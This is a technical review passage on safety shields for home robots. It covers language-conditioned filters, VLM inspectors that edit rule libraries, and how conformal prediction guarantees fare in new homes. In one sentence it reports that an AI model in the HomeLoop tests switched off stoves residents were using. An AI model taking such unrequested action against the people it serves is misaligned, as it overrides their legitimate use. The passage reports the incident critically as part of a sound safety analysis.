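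A picture can help specify something that is hard to put into words, such as a cord looped through a handle, but it doesn't show which feature matters. A photograph of a cat on a rug could mean "avoid cats" or "avoid the rug". Agrawal and colleagues resolved this ambiguity for their tasks by training the filter to compare positions. The filter also works only with pictures like those in its training data, so it offers little help with an object the robot has never seen.

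In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) used phrases such as "avoid the milk box". They tested a single camera-based filter in 50 simulated scenes per task.

| Task | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, with filter | Success, no filter | Success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block to a goal | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Wipe a table | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |

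These results are weak for a safety device, especially in wiping, where the robot completed almost none of the task and still hit the forbidden object in most scenes. The filter did better when the robot had to pick up three coloured blocks in the right order. The robot succeeded in 80% of scenes with the filter and in none without it.

In a separate test with one forbidden object and one permitted one, the collision rate in the block-moving task rose from 26% with familiar objects to 52% with unfamiliar ones. The filter also handles only the types of constraint it was trained on, so a new noun may work to some extent but a new kind of rule will not.

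Tabbara and colleagues had hoped that a VLM could judge when the robot had broken a rule, which would let designers train filters for rules that are hard to express as distances. The best of 11 models recognised only 56.4% of violations, although it correctly passed 95.2% of images that showed no violation. More recent models may do better. Missed violations are worse than false alarms for a shield, because a new rule is of little use if the robot often fails to detect that it has broken it.

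### Who may change a rule

In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give software almost complete control over the rules. Their system keeps a library of safety rules in ordinary language. One model selects the rules that apply to a task, GPT-5.5 makes a plan, and an inspector (another VLM) passes or rejects it. After rejecting a plan, the inspector corrects the list of rules for that scene and may add or drop rules. GPT-5.5 reviews the corrections, and any new rules it approves go into the library. The system calls a person only after the inspector has rejected three plans.

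The best inspector made the right decision in 97.7% of 390 test cases and supplied 98.1% of the missing rules. It has a lot to correct, because the selection model found only 37.5% of the applicable rules in new scenes. When the whole system worked through 50 scenes in five batches of ten, people judged the final plan safe and complete in three, four, two, two and five scenes, respectively. These numbers are too small and uneven to show that the system improved with experience.

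The most worrying part of this design is that the system trains its selection model on dropped rules, as examples of rules that don't apply. If the inspector wrongly drops a rule about hot liquids and animals, and the reviewer agrees, the robot becomes less likely to select that rule in future, even though it is still in the library. The reviewer is the same model that made the plan, so it may overlook the same things it overlooked when planning.

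A safer arrangement would let software add restrictions immediately but require a person's approval to weaken or remove one. If φ is the approved specification and ψ is a rule the machine has written, the shield enforces

φ ∧ ψ

Every sequence of actions that satisfies both φ and ψ satisfies φ, so a badly chosen ψ can't undo the approved protection. If enforcing both would leave the robot without a safe action, the shield suspends ψ and keeps φ. Corsi and colleagues' step for removing dead ends could detect such conflicts in advance, at least for rules that fit their templates.

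The main objection is that restrictions can cause harm too. A machine-written rule against approaching anyone on the floor would stop the robot from bringing a phone to someone who had fallen. Unnecessary rules also accumulate. If the robot adds one a day and each independently blocks 1% of useful actions, the rules would block about 26% after 30 days. Machine-written rules should therefore expire, perhaps after a day, unless someone approves them. Expiry would never reduce protection below the approved level.

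A new rule can make the specification logically stricter by requiring an action, such as turning off the stove, rather than preventing one. In the *HomeLoop* tests, an AI model switched off stoves that residents were using. Machine-written rules that require an action should need approval, or the robot should at least ask whoever is in the kitchen first.

Changing the labels or the lists of permitted objects must require permission, just as changing the rules does, because a robot that adds cushions to such a list can weaken a sleeping cat's protection without changing the rule itself.

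A person's approval isn't a complete safeguard either. Reading a rule back in plain English, as Safety Chip does, helps an owner check its meaning but not foresee its effects. Owners also shouldn't be able to change every rule. An adult in the household could reasonably decide that the robot may carry tea past the tortoise, but only the manufacturer should be able to remove the rule about people, and only after testing. A child who asks for a knife shouldn't be able to change any rule.

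Occasionally a rule has to be weakened before anyone can be asked. In the mine, the pump can't both run and stay off, so waiting for approval means choosing one of the two. Logic alone doesn't determine which guarantee to weaken. Georgescu and colleagues kept the methane rule because they judged an explosion the greater danger. Designers of home robots could make such judgements in advance by ranking the rules, so that an automatic repair weakens the rule about delivering the tea before the rule about keeping a distance from a child.

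## What conformal prediction guarantees in a new home

Every rule in a shield depends on labels that may be wrong. Conformal prediction can quantify that risk. It replaces a detector's single guess with a set of possible labels, which contains the true label at a rate the designer chooses, such as 95%. This works with any detector, even a poor one. But the rate is an average over cases like those used for calibration, and a new home may differ from them. Ten calibration homes are too few to support a 95% guarantee for an eleventh, no matter how many objects each one contains. And if an object's class is missing from the detector's vocabulary, the set cannot contain the true label.

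### From scores to a set of labels

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained detector and n labelled examples that played no part in its training. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe it for numerical predictions. For labels, the steps are:

1. Score each calibration example by how badly the detector did on it. A common score is one minus the probability the detector gave to the true label.
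2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up".
3. For a new object, score every label in the vocabulary in the same way, and keep each label that scores no higher than the threshold.

Suppose nine household objects have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.06, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, and the target is 80%. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70, and the robot keeps every label with a probability of at least 30%. In the hallway, the detector gives the toddler a 55% chance of being a doll, 35% of being a child and 10% of being a cushion, so the set is {doll, child}. If the shield treats `near_person` as true whenever any label in the set is a person, it blocks the step with the tea, even though "doll" is the most probable label.

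The proof compares the score of the new object's true label with the other nine scores. If the ten objects are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability, the new score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks (ignoring ties). It is no higher than the threshold exactly when it is among the lowest eight, which has a probability of 80%. The proof doesn't depend on the detector's accuracy. A worse detector therefore has the same coverage, but its sets are larger.

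Coverage is an average over cases, so it can be high even when the prediction sets are wrong for every case of one kind. If children make up 5% of what a robot meets, its prediction sets could be right about everything else, wrong about every child, and still have 95% coverage.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. A different nine objects would give a different threshold, and with only nine, the true coverage will be below 57% or above 96% about one time in ten. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, coverage typically varies by less than two percentage points.

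### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) applies conformal prediction to language models that plan a robot's actions. In its system, KnowNo, the model proposes four next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave should ask which one if a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

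The researchers calibrated the system on 400 scenarios, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label. They then set a target of 85% and tested the system on a robot in an office kitchen. The table compares it with a simpler method that adds up the model's own probabilities and was tuned to choose the right plan as often as the system did.

| Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
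| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Uncalibrated probabilities | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The language model in these tests was Google's PaLM 2, which is several generations old. When the researchers replaced it with GPT-3.5, without running the physical robot, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the rate of requests for help rose to 86%. A current model would probably ask much less often, which matters because frequent questions encourage careless answers.

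The gap between 87% and 76% arises because the guarantee covers the choice of plan, not whether the robot carries it out successfully. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model mentions every relevant object. If a cat is asleep in the laundry basket and the description leaves it out, the model can assign such high confidence to putting the towel in the basket that the robot won't ask for help. The fifth option, which helps when the right plan is missing from the list, doesn't help here.

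For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole tasks, because each step affects the next and so can't be treated as a separate case. They gave each task the score of its worst step. In a food-sorting test with a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of tasks, though it asked for help at least once in 92% of them.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to temporal logic planning in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*. In their planner, HERACLEs, the atomic propositions are sub-tasks written in English. A symbolic planner sets the order of the sub-tasks, a language model generates the actions for each, and conformal prediction handles the model's uncertainty.

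*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) addresses an earlier stage, translating English instructions into LTL formulas, and lets the user set the rate of correct translations. This could supplement the human check in Safety Chip. But even a 95% rate is low for safety rules, because 20 independently translated rules would all be correct only 36% of the time.

### Larger boxes and wider margins

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, used conformal prediction to correct a detector that draws three-dimensional boxes around furniture. The boxes are often too small or slightly out of place. Each calibration room's score was the smallest margin that, added to every side of every box, would make the boxes enclose the real furniture from every sampled viewpoint. For a target of 85%, the threshold was 0.73 metres.

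With that margin, the robot treats a chair half a metre wide as a block almost two metres wide, which would close off most hallways. The robot regains some of the space by moving and looking again. It treats a spot as occupied only if every view so far puts it inside an enlarged box. This is sound as long as the boxes enclose the furniture from every viewpoint, which conformal prediction guarantees for at least 85% of rooms.

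A four-legged robot then crossed a real room with 30 different arrangements of chairs, and stayed safe in 90% of the trials. With a margin of only 2 centimetres, based on the average viewpoint instead of the worst one, it hit a chair in half the trials. This is good evidence for calibrating on the worst error in a room, although 30 trials leave a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 98% for the safety rate. The obstacles were all chairs, and none moved. The method for regaining space would fail with a cat, because it would still treat a spot that one view had cleared as clear after the cat walked into it.

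*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to rules that depend on what an object is. A simulated outdoor robot had to stay four metres from people but only half a metre from trees. Each cell of its map had a conformal set of labels, and the robot kept the largest distance that any label in the set required. When a person stood partly behind a tree, the most likely label was "tree", but the set also contained "person", so the robot had to stay four metres away.

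With a target of 90%, the prediction sets contained every true label in 90.2% of 61 new environments. The robot finished safely in 96.7% of the environments, compared with 65.6% for a planner that used only the most likely label. The prediction sets give the same kind of protection that the set {doll, child} gives the toddler.

### Why a home counts as one case

The rank argument fails if a designer treats every object in every home as an exchangeable case. Objects in one home share lighting and reflect one family's taste, so they resemble each other more than they resemble objects elsewhere. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) describes the same problem with pupils from a sample of classrooms, where the classrooms may be exchangeable even though the pupils, pooled across classrooms, are not.

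As an extreme example, suppose a company records 1,000 objects in each of ten homes, and the detector's errors depend only on the lighting, so all the objects in a home have the same score. The 10,000 scores then have only ten different values, and the threshold for a 95% target is the score of the worst-lit home. An eleventh home has a 1 in 11 chance of being worse lit than all the others. The prediction sets miss every object in it if it is, and none otherwise. Coverage is therefore about 91% instead of 95%.

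The same reasoning limits guarantees about whole homes. Designers can give each home a single score, such as its worst error, as Dixit and colleagues did for rooms. If the new home is exchangeable with the K calibration homes, it has a probability of 1/(K + 1) of having the worst score. No threshold taken from the calibration homes can rule this out, so an informative guarantee about a whole home cannot have an error rate below 1/(K + 1) unless the designers make further assumptions about how homes differ.

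With ten homes and a 95% target, the formula gives the 11th smallest of ten scores (⌈11 × 0.95⌉ = 11), which doesn't exist, so the method sets the threshold to infinity. The robot then keeps every label for every object, or treats the whole room as occupied, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless. A 95% target needs at least 19 homes, because ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19.

| Target for a new home | Fewest calibration homes | Fewest for 99% confidence in one calibration set |
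|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 44 |
| 95% | 19 | 90 |
| 99% | 99 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 4,603 |

The last column matters more to a manufacturer, which would calibrate once and then sell many robots. Ren et al. and Dixit et al. both use this stricter guarantee. If the threshold is the highest of K scores, the probability that the true coverage is below 1 − α is at most (1 − α)^K. For 95% coverage and 90 homes, that bound is just under 1%.

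These numbers are large compared with the trials so far. Dobb-E and OK-Robot were each tested in ten homes, which is too few for a 95% guarantee no matter how many attempts each robot made. With only the minimum number of homes, the single worst home also determines how cautious the robot is for every customer. A less extreme threshold requires data from more homes.

A designer can settle for a guarantee about one new object instead of the whole home. With data from K homes, the method from Lee and colleagues gives each home a total weight of 1/(K + 1), shared equally among its objects, and assigns the remaining 1/(K + 1) to an infinite score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. This handles homes with different numbers of objects, but it still needs at least 19 homes for a 95% guarantee. That guarantee can hold even if the robot is always wrong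 in one home out of 20, as long as it makes no errors in the other 19. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) had already noted that some methods for grouped data need a minimum amount of data to give useful prediction sets.

### Correcting for homes that differ

Even 1,000 calibration homes may not be exchangeable with the customer's, for example if they all belong to young volunteers and the customer is elderly. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested a milder change by varying the number and position of the trees and changing the time of day from midday to dawn and dusk. The share of environments in which the prediction sets contained every true label fell from 90.2% to 80.3%. The drop amounts to only six more failures in 61 environments, so its size is uncertain.

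If the designers know how the new home differs, they can reweight the calibration cases. In a method that Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, each case x has the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_cal(x)

where p_new and p_cal are the probabilities of seeing x in the new home and in the calibration data. Suppose 10% of the calibration images are dim, compared with 40% in the new home. A dim image then has a weight of 4 and a bright one a weight of about 0.67, so errors in dim light count six times as much. The method requires an accurate ratio, and an image must have the same chance of showing a cat in both places. It can't help with things that never appeared in the calibration data, because there is nothing to reweight.

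Barber and colleagues worked out how much coverage could be lost when the change is unknown. The designer chooses a fixed weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each calibration case, and coverage is then at least

1 − α − (Σ w_i d_i) / (1 + Σ w_i)

Here d_i measures how much the probability distribution of the data changes if the new case and calibration case i swap places. It is a total variation distance, which is 0 if the distribution stays the same and 1 if the original and swapped distributions do not overlap.

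Suppose 50 calibration cases come from homes similar to the new one, with d_i = 0.02, and 49 come from very different homes, with d_i = 0.3. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 15.7 percentage points, so a 90% target guarantees only about 74%. Reducing the weight of the dissimilar cases to 0.1 cuts the possible loss to 4.4 points. The formula is a good reason to calibrate in similar homes, but it can't be used to certify a particular new home, because nobody knows these distances for a home the robot hasn't entered.

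Online adjustment avoids the need to know the distances by correcting the threshold as the robot works. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoSMO*, use it on a robot that keeps different distances from different kinds of object. A small onboard model compares what the camera sees with the known labels, and a stronger "expert" model supplies the true labels a moment later. After each check, the software updates its working error rate:

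α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

The term err_t is 1 if the set missed a true label near the robot and 0 otherwise. With a target α of 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.045, which makes later sets larger. A success raises α_t by 0.005, so nine successes cancel out one miss.

If α_t starts at 0.1, the average error over T checks is within 19/T of the target, without any assumption about the home. This bound is ten percentage points after 190 checks and one point after 1,900. The checks test the current threshold on slightly old observations, so the bound for what the robot sees now is looser if the scene is changing quickly. A good long-run average also doesn't rule out frequent errors in the first few minutes, or misses that all involve the toddler. If the expert also mistakes the toddler for a doll, the software records a success.

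The researchers tested the system in 2,195 simulated journeys through scanned buildings. A journey ended if the robot came closer to an object than the limit for that type of object.

| Method | Came too close | Reached every target |
|---|---|---|
| No extra distance for any type | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Distance for the most likely label | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| CoSMO | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Largest distance around everything | 8.9% | 8.7% |

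CoSMO is almost as safe as keeping the largest distance from everything, and it gets stuck less often. On a real four-legged robot, its prediction sets contained the true label 90.7% of the time, while the most likely label was right only 58.1% of the time. Yet the robot came too close to something in 5 of 30 journeys and reached its goal in only 14. Each journey involves many labels, and one set that omits the true label at the wrong moment is enough to make the journey fail.

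CoSMO starts with no labels and adds each one when the expert first identifies it. The guarantee doesn't apply to a label until then. If no known label fits an object, the prediction set is empty and the robot adds no extra distance, relying on its geometric map alone. This is the opposite of default-deny, and it seems the wrong choice for a robot carrying tea.

### Twenty labels from the new home

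A short calibration in the customer's own home is probably the most practical remedy. If later cases there are exchangeable with the first ones, ordinary split conformal prediction can give a 95% prediction set for the next case from 19 labelled examples, with no calibration data from other homes. The threshold would be the worst of the 19 scores, so the sets could be very large.

*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) combines a few examples from the new group with data from other groups. The method treats the new group as if it were like the others but with part of its data missing. It determines how much is missing by assuming that the new group's full size matches that of another group chosen at random.

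In their simulations, the older method always returned an infinitely wide interval, because it had ten calibration groups and a 95% target, and 1/11 is more than 5%. The new method gave finite intervals once it had 14 observations from the new group. The average width was 21.3 with 15 observations and 15.8 with 20, with 95% coverage. The researchers also predicted people's incomes in areas of California, with a 90% target. Twenty local observations reduced the average interval width from roughly $523,000 to $175,000, and coverage stayed above the target.

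Nobody seems to have tested this method on a home robot, but it would require little from the family. On the first day, the robot could ask them to name 20 things. The guarantee would hold only if those things were a random sample of what the robot will meet later. A tour of the living room on a quiet morning wouldn't provide one, because it would include cushions and lamps but miss the oxygen tube a visitor brings later that week. The guarantee also covers only the next case, averaged over homes, and not everything the robot will meet in a particular home.

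### When the right label isn't on the list

All these corrections concern how well the detector scores labels it already has. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that if a share p of new cases belongs to classes that have never appeared in the data, standard coverage can fall to 1 − α − p and can never exceed 1 − p. In one of their examples, half of all new cases have new labels, so coverage is at most 50% despite a 90% target.

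If 6% of encounters are new, the invented figure used here, and the target is 90%, coverage could be as low as 84%. If 20% of the encounters in a new home are new, coverage is between 70% and 80%. A lower α makes the sets of known labels larger, but it can't raise coverage above 80%.

A conformal outlier test offers a partial answer by checking whether an object looks like the familiar ones at all. It needs a score for strangeness, such as distance in feature space, and n familiar examples. The new object's p-value is

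p = (1 + number of familiar examples at least as strange) / (n + 1)

and the robot flags the object if p is at most α. If only 2 of 99 familiar examples are as strange as a visitor's ferret, p is 3/100, and a test at the 5% level flags the ferret.

Conformal prediction guarantees that the test flags at most 5% of familiar objects, averaged over calibration sets. It doesn't limit how many unfamiliar objects the test accepts. When flagging 5% of familiar objects, the best rejection rule in the earlier comparison would accept 44% of unfamiliar ones.

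*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a test of this kind to detect failures in a two-armed robot. The test's threshold is set using normal runs only, so it needs no examples of failure. According to the paper, the guarantee does not strictly hold in use, because a robot's observations are correlated over time and conditions change as sensors drift and parts wear out.

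Xie and colleagues instead add a "joker" to the set of labels, meaning "something not seen before". They turn the Good–Turing estimate into a p-value to decide when to leave the joker out. If 60 of 1,000 logged encounters were with kinds seen only once, the basic p-value for "this is new" is the same for every object: (60 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or 6.1%.

A more useful version also takes appearance into account, counting only those of the 60 one-off objects that look at least as ordinary as the new one. For a plain mug, that might be four objects, which gives a p-value of 5/1,001, or 0.5%. For the ferret, it might be 55, which gives 5.6%. The robot leaves the joker out of the set when the p-value is at or below a chosen limit. A shield could apply default-deny whenever the set includes the joker, so the robot would keep its tea away from the ferret but not from the mug.

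A limit of 5% guarantees that at most 5% of all encounters are with something new that gets no joker. But if only 6% of encounters are with something new, the robot can miss five-sixths of them and stay within the limit. Ensuring that it misses at most a tenth requires a limit of 0.6%, and the robot will then attach jokers to familiar objects much more often. Xie and colleagues propose choosing the limits from the data. This can break the formal guarantee, although coverage held up in their tests.

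Their proof also assumes that all encounters are exchangeable, so a new home raises the same problem as before. Like the other rejection rules, the joker can't help if the detector never draws a box around a cat. CoSMO's safety guarantee assumes reliable obstacle detection, and the guarantee from Sundarsingh and colleagues excludes objects that return no sensor reading.
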